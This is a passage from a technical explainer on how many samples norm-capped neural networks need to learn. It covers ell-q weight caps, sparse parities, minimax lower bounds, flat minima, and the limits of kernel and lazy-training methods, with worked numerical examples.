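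The next table adds q = 4 and the number of samples guaranteed to be enough, which is (C/ε)^d. Here C is √d · c^L for q ≤ 2 and d^(1 − 1/q) · c^L · B^((L − 1)(1 − 2/q)) for q ≥ 2.

| q | Best s | Samples necessary | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 253 | 4 × 10⁸⁵ |
| 2 | 15 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 15 | 5 × 10⁸⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| ∞ | 15 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10²⁴³ |

As before, the upper bounds on the number of samples come from predicting each box's central value. The network's slope is at most the product of the layers' amplifications, so the upper and lower bounds contain the same factor c^L and the same power of the width.

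The upper and lower bounds on the error differ by a factor that depends on d and q. Berner and colleagues note that this factor is moderate in low dimensions but grows with d. For s = d = 15, the upper bound is about 2 million times the lower bound for q = 1, 45,000 times for q = 2 and 350,000 times for q = ∞. The corresponding gap in the number of samples involves the fifteenth power of this factor.

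The table shows that learning is easier with an ell-2 cap of 2 than with an ell-∞ cap of 2, since the number sufficient for q = 2 is far below the number necessary for q = ∞. Because of the gaps, it doesn't establish a similar difference between q = 1 and q = 2. The low figure of 253 for q = 1 could mean that these networks are easy to learn, or only that the proof gives a weak bound.

For q = 1, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is slightly better. Under an ell-1 cap of 2, the absolute values of the weights entering any unit sum to at most 2, so a layer can at most double the largest coordinate difference between two inputs. After seven layers, the slope is at most 128 in the maximum norm. Cutting each side of the cube into 65,536 pieces then gives an error of at most 1/1024, which takes 65,536¹⁵ samples, or about 2 × 10⁷². The number of samples needed could still be anywhere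 between 253 and that upper bound.

### The exponent of the error does not depend on q

For fixed s, reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the lower bound by 10^s, whatever the norm. A small q only reduces the constant that is raised to the power s. At moderate accuracy this can make the bound useless for large s, but the bound grows exponentially in s again once the error is small enough. For q = 1 and the same networks, the best values of s give the following bounds.

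| Uniform error | Best s | Samples necessary for q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 235 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 34 million |
| 0.00001 | 15 | 8 × 10²⁰ |

Berner and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A stronger regulariser reduces Ω, but the sample size can still grow exponentially with the input dimension. This growth is visible only at very small errors.

For q ≤ 2, the lower bound at a fixed error also stops growing once there are enough inputs. At an error of 1/1024 and q = 1, the best s is 3 even with a million inputs and unlimited width, so the bound stays at 253. For q = 2, the best s would be 63 if the network had at least 63 inputs and enough width, and the bound would level off at about 2 × 10²⁷. For q = ∞, the bound does not level off in this example. More interacting inputs require more width, which increases Ω.

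If the hard targets depend on only three coordinates, the lower bounds at an error of 1/1024 are 253 for q = 1, about 184,000 for q = 2 and 10³⁴ for q = ∞. Judging by this lower bound, the norm greatly affects how hard even sparse targets are to learn.

With noisy labels, the exponent can also depend on the dimension when every parameter is bounded. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a setting for least-squares ReLU networks with bounded outputs and parameters in which the average error falls at the minimax rate n^(−α/(2α + d)), but the uniform error falls only at the rate n^(−1/(d + 1)). For d = 15 and smoothness α = 5, ignoring constants, an average error of 0.1 takes about 10⁵ samples, while a uniform error of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁶.

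### Equal c is not an equal constraint

The comparison so far uses c = 2 for every norm, which favours small q. The ell-q norm of a fixed vector never increases with q, so the ell-1 ball of radius c lies inside the ell-2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the ell-∞ ball. For two weights and c = 1, these are a diamond of area 2, a disc of area 3.14 and a square of area 4. The difference is much larger for a whole layer. A 45-by-45 matrix with every entry equal to 2 has an ell-∞ norm of 2, which is exactly at the cap, but its ell-2 norm is 90 and its ell-1 norm is 4,050.

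For equal c, the class of targets grows with q. A larger class is at least as hard to learn, so the true number of samples needed cannot decrease as q increases. How fast it increases depends on which targets the same c allows under each norm. We can make the comparison fairer by choosing c for each norm so that the amplification per layer is the same.

With width 45, an ell-∞ cap of 2 lets each full hidden layer amplify a signal by a factor of 90. An ell-1 cap of 90 allows the same amplification through a single weight. This cap gives a lower bound of 4 × 10¹⁶⁴ samples, more than the 10¹⁶⁰ for the ell-∞ cap.

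Conversely, an ell-∞ cap of 2/45 limits the amplification to 2, the same as an ell-2 cap of 2. This reduces the lower bound for the ell-∞ cap from 10¹⁶⁰ samples to 2, compared with 7 × 10¹⁵ for the ell-2 cap. I would therefore compare the values of c that training produces before using the table to argue that one type of regularisation is better than another.

### The same dividing line for average error

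The exponent 1 − 2/q also appears in bounds for average error. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks in terms of the product of the layers' norms. For ell-q norms with finite q ≥ 2, their bound contains the factor

(2 · B^(1 − 2/q))^(L − 1).

For q ≤ 2, the factor is 2^(L − 1), which does not depend on the width. A cap on the weights can then limit the gap between training error and true error even for networks of unlimited width.

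They also show that the dependence on width is unavoidable for q > 2 in networks with at least three layers. To do this, they copy a unit B times and add a layer that averages the copies with weights of 1/B. This does not change the function if the unit's output is never negative. Copying multiplies the norm of the unit's incoming weights by B^(1/q), and the averaging weights have norm B^(1/q − 1), so the product of the norms changes by a factor of B^(2/q − 1). With 10,000 copies, this factor is 1/100 for q = 4, 1 for q = 2, and 10,000 for q = 1.

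With enough copies, a network can therefore fit any list of ±1 labels while the product of its norms stays as small as we like. If the width is unlimited, capping the ell-4 norms alone gives no guarantee about performance on new data. At a fixed width, counting parameters still gives a useful bound on average error, as in the earlier calculation for networks with 32-bit weights.

Depth still matters when q ≤ 2. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the sample complexity can grow exponentially with depth even for q = 1, if the overall norm of the weights is capped.

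### Counting connections instead of capping them

Values of q below 1 emphasize sparsity even more. The formula then defines a quasi-norm rather than a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. For q = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4. As q approaches zero, the sum of the q-th powers of the entries approaches the number of nonzero entries.

A bound on the ell-q quasi-norm of the weights limits how many of them can be large. If the quasi-norm is at most A, then at most (A/t)^q weights can exceed t in absolute value. For A = 10 and t = 0.1, that is at most 100 weights for q = 1 and 10 for q = 1/2.

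Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use this property to bound the gap between training and test performance in classification. Their bounds cover 0 < q ≤ 1, so they overlap with Berner and colleagues' theorem only at q = 1. In the proof, they split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count as parameters, and many small ones, which they control through their norm. The order q can differ between layers and can be chosen after training to get the tightest bound.

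In the limit q → 0, the gap is at most of order

√(L · N/n),

up to logarithms and smaller terms, where N is the number of nonzero weights. At q = 1 and equal hidden widths, a factor of about √B remains in the bound, but it disappears as q approaches zero.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives companion bounds for a different kind of sparsity, in which the weight matrices have low rank. A diagonal 45-by-45 matrix of full rank has only 45 nonzero entries, so counting connections gives the better bound. The rank-based bound is better for a dense matrix of rank one.

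Nong and Ledent trained convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image collection with a q = 1/2 penalty. Their bounds were much tighter than a bound based on the total number of parameters, but they acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks. Because these are upper bounds, they also don't prove that a network with more connections needs more samples.

Sparse connectivity doesn't make small uniform error easy to achieve either. The bumps in the q ≤ 2 construction are already sparse. With 15 interacting inputs and depth 7, each bump uses 80 nonzero weights and at most 45 nonzero biases. If we treat the biases as weights on a constant input, N is at most 125, and the formula of Nong and Ledent suggests about 9 million samples for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting all 10,890 possible weights would give about 760 million samples.

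But suppose we want a uniform error of 1/1024 on the class of all networks with at most 125 nonzero parameters, each at most 2 in absolute value. This class contains every bump of this kind and limits the size of each parameter separately, so the factor (3s)^(2/q) drops out of the lower bound. The bound becomes 512¹⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰ samples.

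## When do small weights make the sample size depend on log d, on d, or exponentially on d?

When the weights are capped and error is measured on average, how fast the number of samples needed grows with d depends on which norm is capped. Linear functions are the simplest example.

### Linear functions

Consider all functions w · x where the input x has d entries, each +1 or −1, and the weight vector w has an ell-q norm of at most 1. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) determines the Rademacher complexity of this class for every q ≥ 1, up to constant factors and, when q = 1, a logarithmic factor.

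The complexity is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the largest value of w · z, where z = (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. By duality, the largest value of w · z over the ell-q unit ball is the ell-q* norm of z, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1. Each entry of z is an average of n random signs, so its typical size is 1/√n. For q above 1, the norm of d such entries is of order

d^(1/q*)/√n = d^(1 − 1/q)/√n.

For q = 1, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of z. The best w puts all its weight on the coordinate that best matches the random signs. The largest of d averages exceeds the typical one only by a logarithmic factor, and the complexity is at most √(2 ln(2d)/n). If the input entries are independent, the largest average grows like √(ln d), so a better analysis would not remove the logarithm.

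The table gives the number of samples that brings the upper bound on the complexity down to 0.1.

| Norm with a cap of 1 | Complexity | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ell-1 | √(2 ln(2d)/n) | 1,520 | 2,902 |
| ell-2 | √(d/n) | 100,000 | 100 million |
| ell-∞ | d/√n | 100 million | 10¹⁴ |

As with uniform error, the same cap on different norms allows outputs of different sizes. For independent ±1 entries, the root mean square of w · x is the ell-2 norm of w, so an ell-∞ cap of 1 allows outputs of typical size √d. Lowering that cap to 1/√d limits the typical output to 1 and gives a complexity of √(d/n), the same as for an ell-2 cap of 1. Under an ell-1 cap, the complexity still depends on d only through log d.

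A particular learner can need far fewer samples than the Rademacher complexity suggests. With d = 1,000, an ell-∞ cap of 1 on the weights and noise of variance 1, reducing the Rademacher complexity to 0.01 takes 10 billion samples. Ordinary least squares has a squared error of about d/n, so it reaches 0.01 with about 100,000 samples, even without the cap. Without noise, 1,000 linearly independent examples determine w exactly.

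The ell-1 cap helps when samples are scarce. Minimising the training error under this cap gives a squared error of order √((log d)/n). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 for d = 1,000,000 takes about 140,000 samples with the cap and 100 million with least squares. Least squares gives a smaller error only once n exceeds about d²/ln d, which is 145,000 for d = 1,000.

### A lower bound for every learner of shallow networks

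Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, proved lower bounds that hold for any learner. Their targets are shallow networks of any width,

f(x) = Σ c_k φ(θ_k · x − b_k), with φ(z) = √2 sin(πz).

The ell-1 norm of each inner weight vector θ_k is at most v₀, and the absolute values of the outer weights c_k add up to at most v₁. The inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]^d, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1. Up to a constant, the minimax squared error is at least

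- (v₀ v₁² log(1 + d/v₀)/n)^(1/2) if d is large enough compared with v₀ and n,
- (d v₁² log(1 + v₀/d)/n)^(1/2) if v₀ is large enough compared with d and n.

When v₀ is small, the ell-1 cap forces large inner weights to concentrate on a few coordinates, and the required sample size grows with log d. When v₀ is much larger than d, the cap no longer forces this concentration, and the required sample size grows almost in proportion to d. For example, with v₀ = 1,000, increasing d from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound on n by 1.7.

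The proof of the logarithmic bound builds its hard targets from the functions √2 sin(πθ · x), where the entries of θ are non-negative whole numbers that add up to at least 1 and at most v₀. No more than v₀ of these entries can be nonzero, so each sine depends on at most v₀ coordinates. The number of such sines is

M = C(d + v₀, v₀) − 1,

which is 167,668,500 for d = 1,000 and v₀ = 3.

The sines are orthogonal. The product of two of them, with frequency vectors θ and θ′, equals

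cos(π(θ − θ′) · x) − cos(π(θ + θ′) · x).

A cosine averages to zero over the cube if its frequencies are integers and at least one is nonzero. The average product is therefore 0 if θ and θ′ differ and 1 if they are equal.

Each hard target is a sum of T different sines, each with outer weight v₁/T, so the outer weights add up to v₁. Its mean square is v₁²/T. The squared distance between two targets is (v₁/T)² times the number of sines that appear in only one of them. To keep the targets far apart, Klusowski and Barron use a constant-weight code, a collection of equal-sized sets, any two of which differ substantially. For T ≤ M/10, a known lemma gives at least √C(M, T) sets of T sines such that, for any two sets, at least T/5 sines belong to only one of them. The squared distance between any two targets is then at least v₁²/(5T). If T is at most √M, the logarithm of the number of targets is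 at least (T/4) ln M.

The n labels carry at most n v₁²/(2T) nats of information about which target produced them. By Fano's inequality, a learner often picks the wrong target if this is less than a fixed fraction of (T/4) ln M. Setting the two equal up to constants gives T of order v₁√(n/ln M), and the learner's squared error is then at least of order

v₁²/T = v₁√(ln M/n).

Since C(d + v₀, v₀) is at least (1 + d/v₀)^v₀, ln M is at least of order v₀ log(1 + d/v₀), which gives the stated bound.

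For example, when T = 100, v₀ = 3, v₁ = 1 and d = 1,000, there are at least e⁷⁶⁵ targets, separated by squared distances of at least 0.002. If the target is chosen at random from these, any learner with at most 76,000 samples identifies it with probability at most 1/2. An estimate with squared error below 0.0005 would identify the target, so the learner's squared error is at least 0.0005 with probability at least 1/2. With d = 1,000,000, the same error bound holds for up to 180,000 samples.

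Solving the general bound for n shows the dependence on d more directly. A squared error of ε² requires at least a constant times

v₀ v₁² log(1 + d/v₀)/ε⁴

samples. For v₀ = 3, the logarithm is 5.8 for d = 1,000 and 12.7 for d = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as many inputs multiply the sample bound by only about 2.2.

### What the two weight caps mean for sparse interactions

The hard targets in this proof are sums of sines that each depend on few coordinates. With v₀ = 3, each sine depends on at most three coordinates, but a target with 100 sines can depend on up to 300.

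The bound grows only linearly with v₀, whereas the sample size needed to learn an arbitrary function of s coordinates grows exponentially with s. The difference comes from v₁, which caps the sum of the outer weights. If a function of variance 1 consists of R equally strong orthogonal sines, its outer weights are each 1/√R and add up to √R. On ten coordinates there are 1,023 sines with frequencies 0 or 1. A target that uses all of them equally has v₁² = 1,023 when written this way, so the factor v₁² brings back the exponential growth. A small v₁ therefore excludes most functions of many interacting coordinates.

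The condition on d also limits n to at most the order of d³ log d when v₀ = 3 and v₁ = 1. For larger n, the proof would need sets of more than √M sines. For fixed d and v₀ and very large n, a faster rate than n^(−1/2) is possible, just as least squares eventually improves on the ell-1 bound for linear functions.

A sine is a mixture of more common hidden units. Klusowski and Barron show that this class of sine networks is contained in the class of networks of sign units with inner weights of ell-1 norm at most 1 and outer weights that add up to √2πv₀v₁. For clipped linear units, which equal z between −1 and 1 and are constant elsewhere, the inner norm is 2 and the outer total is √2π(v₀² + 1)v₁. For v₀ = 3 and v₁ = 1, these outer totals are about 13 and 44. A clipped linear unit is the difference of two ReLU units plus a constant, so the lower bound also applies to shallow ReLU networks with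 an outer total of about 89 and a free constant.

### Ell-1 and ell-2 caps on the input weights

The upper bounds that Klusowski and Barron cite for large d have exponents of 1/3 or 1/4 instead of 1/2. Francis Bach's *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* gives a better bound for ReLU units. It uses the variation norm of a function, which is the smallest total output weight among shallow networks of any width, with normalised inner weights, that represent the function. The learner minimises the training error while keeping this norm at most δ.

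If the ell-1 norm normalises the inner weights and the loss has slope at most G, the expected value of the largest gap between training risk and true risk is at most

4Gδ√(2 ln(d + 1)/n).

For squared error with bounded labels, G is a constant once δ is fixed. The squared error for a target within the cap is then at most of order √(log d/n), which matches the lower bound's dependence on n and d.

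Normalising the inner weights in ℓ2 norm removes the log d factor, but the bound then scales with the Euclidean length of the inputs, which can be √d when their entries lie between −1 and 1. With an ℓ1 cap on the weights, the scale depends only on the largest input entry in absolute value, which is at most 1 for any d.

Bach's analysis also covers targets outside the class. Suppose the target is Lipschitz and depends on s unknown coordinates. If the cap δ grows suitably with n, the excess risk is at most of order

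- √s · (log d/n)^(1/(s + 3)) · log n with ell-1 input weights,
- √d · n^(−1/(s + 3)) · log n with ell-2 input weights,

where the constants depend on s. The exponent is close to the minimax exponent for average error, 1/(s + 2), and d does not appear in it in either case.

With s = 3, going from 1,000 inputs to a million doubles the number of samples in the ell-1 bound and multiplies it by a billion in the ell-2 bound. The billionfold increase is too pessimistic for a function of three bounded coordinates, because the ell-2 bound allows the relevant part of the input to range over a distance of √d, although its length is at most √3. Using the smaller range replaces √d · n^(−1/6) with (d/n)^(1/6), so the number of samples grows in proportion to d, here by a factor of a thousand.

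These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that an ell-2 cap requires on the order of d samples. Still, there is reason to expect this, because rotating the coordinates leaves ell-2 norms unchanged, so an ell-2 cap does not favor functions of a few original coordinates.

Bach did not find a polynomial-time method that achieves the sample bounds. His procedure adds one hidden unit at a time, and each step looks for the unit v that maximises

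|(1/n) Σ yᵢ max(0, v · zᵢ)|,

where zᵢ is an input with a constant entry added and yᵢ is the number that the current step assigns to that example. Finding a unit within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard. He also tried relaxing the problem to semidefinite programs, which a computer can solve efficiently, but the resulting guarantee again required exponentially many samples in d. Whether another efficient method could keep the good sample bound remained open in his paper.

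### The logarithm in deep networks

Depth does not remove the √(log d/n) rate. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, consider ReLU networks in which the weights entering each first-layer unit have an ell-1 norm of at most 1. The ell-1 norms of all later weight matrices add up to at most v. With Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, they prove that for large enough d the minimax squared error of networks of depth L is at least a constant times

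(v/(L − 1))^(L − 1) · √(log d/n).

The first factor is the product of the later layers' norms when they share the budget equally. At depth 6, it equals 32 for v = 10, 1 for v = 5, and 1/32 for v = 2.5. The same budget can therefore allow large outputs in a shallow network but only tiny outputs in a very deep one.

The proof again combines a large packing with Fano's inequality. The logarithm of the packing number at scale δ is at least of order (log d)/δ² times the square of the first factor. Setting this equal to nδ², as in the proof of the two-part rate, gives a squared error δ² of order √((log d)/n) times the first factor.

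At this rate, a learner needs four times as many samples to halve the squared error, whereas least squares for a linear function with fixed d needs only twice as many. Golestaneh and colleagues see this as support for the common belief that deep learning needs more data than classical methods. They report that trained networks, including convolutional ones, also improved at about the rate 1/√n in regression and classification experiments. However, these experiments used particular data sets, so they cannot test a statement about the hardest target.

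Feng and Simon proved a faster rate of log(d)/n for sparse-input networks, but their theorem keeps the number of hidden units fixed as n grows. The hard networks of Golestaneh and colleagues have a first layer as wide as the input, so the network grows with d. Which rate applies depends on whether the target's complexity is fixed or only its weights are small.

### Minimum-norm networks and long parities

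Choosing the smallest-norm network that fits the data can be a poor way to learn a target, even one with a moderate norm. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, study shallow ReLU networks with inner weights of Euclidean length 1. The R-norm of a function is the smallest total output weight needed to represent it, not counting an added linear function and constant. The target is the product of all d entries of a random ±1 vector. The same results hold, up to constants, for a product of any fixed fraction of the entries, but they do not cover sparse parities.

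A learner that can use any method needs about d examples. By the same counting argument as for sparse parities, 1,010 examples are enough to identify the right parity with probability at least 99.9% when d = 1,000. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the parity efficiently.

The minimum-norm network does badly with this many samples because memorising them costs less than learning the parity. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that a network with a root mean square error of at most 1 − a must have an R-norm of at least ad/8. A network can instead memorise a sample xᵢ with the single unit

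(2/√d) · max(0, xᵢ · x/√d − √d/2),

multiplied by the label. It equals the label at xᵢ, and it is very likely zero at every other sample, because xᵢ · x/√d is then a random number of typical size 1. Memorising all n samples this way costs 2n/√d, which is 64 for n = 1,010 and d = 1,000. The minimum-norm network costs no more than that, so its error is at least 0.48.

Ardeshir and colleagues fit several samples with each unit, which reduces the norm needed to 4n√(ln d)/d with probability at least one half, as long as n is at most a constant times d². In the example, this norm is 10.6, which raises the lower bound on the error to 0.91, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero. In general, the minimum-norm network is hardly better than predicting zero unless n is at least of order d²/√(log d). A sample of order d³ is enough for the network to succeed if its outputs are clipped to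 the range from −1 to 1.

Minimizing the norm also need not produce a function with a simple structure. The zigzag function of the sum of the entries, described earlier, computes the parity of 100 entries exactly, varies in only one direction, and has an R-norm of 1,980. We can get a lower norm by averaging narrow bumps, one for each direction w with entries ±1. The bump for w gives the right parity on inputs with w · x = 0 and zero on the others. Each input satisfies this equation for about 8% of the directions, so dividing the average by 0.08 gives the right parity everywhere. The resulting function uses all of these directions, but its norm is only about 500. Ardeshir and colleagues show that for d entries, any function of a single direction that computes parity exactly has a norm of at least order d^(3/2), while averaging gives a norm of only order d.

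### A norm cap at the wrong depth

A network can also be too shallow for a norm cap to help. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, measure a network by the sum of its squared weights and biases, which is the quantity that weight decay penalises. Each input consists of two random unit vectors x and y of length d, and the target is

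ψ(√d · (x · y)),

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 that is zero outside this interval. This is a compositional target. The inner product is a sum of terms that each use one pair of inputs, and ψ takes a single number.

A depth-3 network can approximate the inner product with one hidden layer and compute the sawtooth with the other. The norm this requires grows only polynomially with d, and by a standard Rademacher argument, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² samples are enough for a squared error of ε. With a depth-2 network, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of samples is exponential in d, even if someone who knows the target chooses the best trade-off between training error and norm.

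The lower bound follows from the same comparison as for parities. A depth-2 network needs a norm exponential in d to bring the squared error below about 0.0003. With probability at least one half, a depth-2 network of norm at most

46 · n^((d + 3)/(d − 1))

fits all n samples exactly. For large d this is close to 46n, so until n is exponential in d, memorising the samples takes a smaller norm than approximating the target. Any learner that trades off training error against norm then chooses a network whose norm is too small to approximate the target.

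The threshold is so low that the theorem does not exclude a depth-2 network that removes more than 99.9% of the squared error of predicting zero, which is about 0.23 for large d. The target also becomes very steep as d grows, with a slope of order d^(3/2). Parkinson and colleagues expect that better bounds are possible on both sides, but whether a similar separation exists for targets with bounded slope is an open problem. They also rule out the reverse separation in their setting by proving that if norm-capped learning at depth 2 needs only polynomially many samples, so does norm-capped learning at depth 3.

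### Flat minima and units that are rarely active

Training often has no explicit norm cap, but the step size of gradient descent limits the solution indirectly. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so gradient descent with large steps can settle only at flat minima. With η = 0.9, the largest curvature must be at most about 2.2.

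Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that flatness bounds a weighted sum of a shallow network's output weights, if the training error is also bounded. Units that are active on little of the data have small factors in this sum. For inputs uniform in the unit ball, a unit that switches on at distance t from the centre has a factor of about (1 − t)^(d + 2), which is 10⁻¹² for d = 10 and t = 0.9. With an output weight of 10, this unit reaches height 1 at the surface of the ball but adds only 10⁻¹¹ to the sum.

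This leaves room for a very large class of functions. Each such unit is active on a cap of depth δ = 1 − t at the edge of the ball. The cap is about √δ wide, so its volume is of order δ^((d + 1)/2), and about δ^(−(d − 1)/2) such caps fit around the ball without overlapping. An adversary includes or omits the unit in each cap at random. If δ^((d + 1)/2) is about 1/n, a cap contains about one noisy sample, and the learner often cannot tell whether its unit is present. The caps together have a volume of order δ, so the squared error is at least of order

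δ = n^(−2/(d + 1)).

Ignoring constants, which may depend on d, a squared error of 0.01 requires 10^(d + 1) samples, or 10¹¹ for d = 10. With weight decay, which counts every unit in full, the gap between training error and true error falls at about n^(−1/4) or faster for any d. At the n^(−1/4) rate, again ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires 10⁸ samples.

The lower bound applies to every learner when the target can be any function with a bounded weighted sum. Liang and colleagues also prove the same rate for the largest gap between training and true error among the stable minima. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent from a random start ends at one of the bad minima, so they tested whether it does in experiments with linear targets and noise of variance 1.

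For d = 5, the error without weight decay fell only as about n^(−0.1) as the sample grew from 32 to 512. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5). For d = 10 and 512 samples, a run with large steps and no weight decay produced units that were each active on at most 10% of the data, and its mean squared error was about 1.1, compared with 0.055 with weight decay. The runs with weight decay also used a much smaller step size, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Still, large steps can produce the rarely active units used in the proof, even when the target varies in only one direction.

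The guarantee from flatness depends strongly on the distribution of the inputs. A follow-up paper, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), bounds the gap between training and true error when the inputs lie on a union of m-dimensional balls inside the d-dimensional space. The gap then falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m + 4)), up to logarithms. For m = 2, a gap of 0.1 takes about 10⁸ samples by this formula, however large d is. If the inputs instead lie on the surface of the unit sphere, a network unit can isolate any single sample, and flatness gives no guarantee because some networks meet the flatness condition while fitting every label exactly.

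The dimension m describes the inputs, not the target. If all 1,000 inputs vary independently, m is 1,000 even if the target depends on only three of them, so this result helps with sparse targets only if the inputs have low-dimensional structure.

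## Why do fixed features and rotation-invariant training miss sparsity?

Many learning methods choose a list of functions of the input, called features, before seeing any labels. They use the labels only to set the weights in a linear combination of these features. Polynomial regression works this way, and so does a network that trains only its output layer. If the target function depends on three unknown coordinates out of 100, the list has to work for every possible triple, which takes far more features than are needed for any single target.

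### The dimension bound

The targets are the C(d, s) sparse parities, and each input entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x) over the inputs. Every parity χ has ⟨χ, χ⟩ = 1. The product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero, so the parities are orthonormal.

N features span a space of dimension at most N. Let u₁, …, u_N be orthonormal functions whose span contains this space. The best approximation to the parity χ_S in the span has squared error

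1 − Σ_k ⟨u_k, χ_S⟩².

By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of any one u_k with all the parities add up to at most 1. Over all N functions the total is at most N, so the squared error, averaged over the parities, is at least

1 − N/C(d, s).

For d = 100 and s = 3 there are 161,700 parities, and 10,000 features leave an average squared error of at least 0.938. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so the features reduce the error by at most about 6%. Reaching an average error of 0.1 takes 145,530 features for s = 3 and about 16 trillion for s = 10. The bound is tight because using N of the parities as the features gives an error of 0 on those parities and 1 on the rest.

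A bound on the average error over parities still allows some parities to be easy, but random features usually rule this out. If the distribution of the features stays the same when we reorder the coordinates, the expected error is the same for every triple of coordinates, so the bound holds for each parity separately.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) extends the bound to targets that are only nearly orthogonal, using a lemma from Andrew Barron's 1993 paper on sigmoidal networks. Barron compared fixed functions with hidden units that adapt to the target, for the spectral Barron functions with α = 1. The squared error is of order 1/N with N adaptive units, but with N fixed functions the worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than N^(−2/d). For d = 100, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many adaptive units but, at this rate,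 10⁵⁰ times as many fixed functions.

The Kolmogorov N-width of a class is the worst-case error of the best N fixed functions. *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025) states that, for functions on the d-dimensional unit cube with a bounded first derivative, an error of ε needs at least 1/ε^d fixed functions.

### Why kernel methods have the same limit

A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, for example by exp(−‖x − x′‖²). From n samples, a kernel method returns a function of the form

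α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_nK(x, x_n).

The labels affect only the coefficients. The n functions K(x, xᵢ) depend on the sample points alone, so they act as n fixed features, and the dimension bound applies with N = n. To guarantee an expected squared error of ε on every sparse parity, a kernel method therefore needs at least

(1 − ε) · C(d, s)

samples. For d = 100, s = 3 and ε = 0.1 that is 145,530, whereas exhaustive search almost certainly identifies the right triple from 40.

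Changing the kernel doesn't help unless the choice uses knowledge of the target. Even choosing among ten kernels after seeing the labels only enlarges the span to that of 10n functions. Hsu points out that the bound also holds if the learner chooses the sample points, provided it chooses them all before seeing any labels. Other efficient algorithms that choose their points this way can learn sparse parities from a number of samples polynomial in s and log d.

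The bound applies only to squared error, which can be large even when every predicted label is correct. For example, the predictor 0.01 · x₄x₁₇x₆₀ has a squared error of 0.98 against x₄x₁₇x₆₀, but its sign is always right. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) explains that proving equally strong bounds for the fraction of wrong labels, for any explicit class, would have major consequences in complexity theory.

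Capping the weights excludes such tiny but correct outputs. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y · f(x)) equals 1 for a prediction of zero and penalises correct answers with small margins. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) considers N features between −1 and 1 and a weight vector of Euclidean length at most B. For odd s > 3 and at least 16s underlying binary features, some parity-like problem forces a hinge loss of at least

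p · (1 − √(2N) · B/2^s),

where p depends on the input distribution. With s = 15, N = 10,000 and B = 10, the factor in brackets is 0.96.

### Networks whose features barely move

A neural network can change its features, but in some training regimes it hardly does. If the network is very wide and the initial weights have a suitable scale, each weight moves so little that a first-order Taylor expansion describes the whole of training. The trained network is then approximately

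f(x; θ₀) + Σ_j (θ_j − θ₀_j) · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θ_j,

where θ₀ holds the initial weights. The derivatives are fixed functions of x, one for each parameter. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, describe this "lazy" regime for two-layer networks. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the initial hidden units, and those with respect to the input weights are the slopes of these units times the input entries.

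A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,100 weights without biases. In the lazy regime it therefore leaves an average squared error of about 0.94 on the parities of three entries. More width adds features, but the number of samples still limits the result. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients at the n training points, so the change in the output is a combination of n kernel functions, with

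K(x, x′) = Σ_j ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θ_j · ∂f(x′; θ₀)/∂θ_j.

An infinitely wide lazy network thus needs about C(d, s) samples too. Training that changes the features can escape the bound. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes an example by Daniely and Malach in which gradient descent on a depth-two network learns sparse parities over a specially chosen input distribution. In this example, every kernel method of polynomial dimension and norm has a hinge loss of at least 1/3.

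If lazy networks are so limited, it is puzzling that kernel methods do nearly as well as networks on some image collections. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the distribution of the inputs. In their model the target depends on d₀ directions, and the inputs vary more along these directions than along the others, with a variance ratio of r². The sample size of a kernel method then depends on the effective dimension

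max(d₀, d/r²)

in place of d. With d = 10,000, d₀ = 10 and r² = 100, the effective dimension is 100. Fitting the cubic part of the target takes about 100³ = 10⁶ samples, ignoring logarithms, compared with 10¹² if all directions vary equally. Independent ±1 entries are the unfavourable case, because the relevant coordinates do not stand out.

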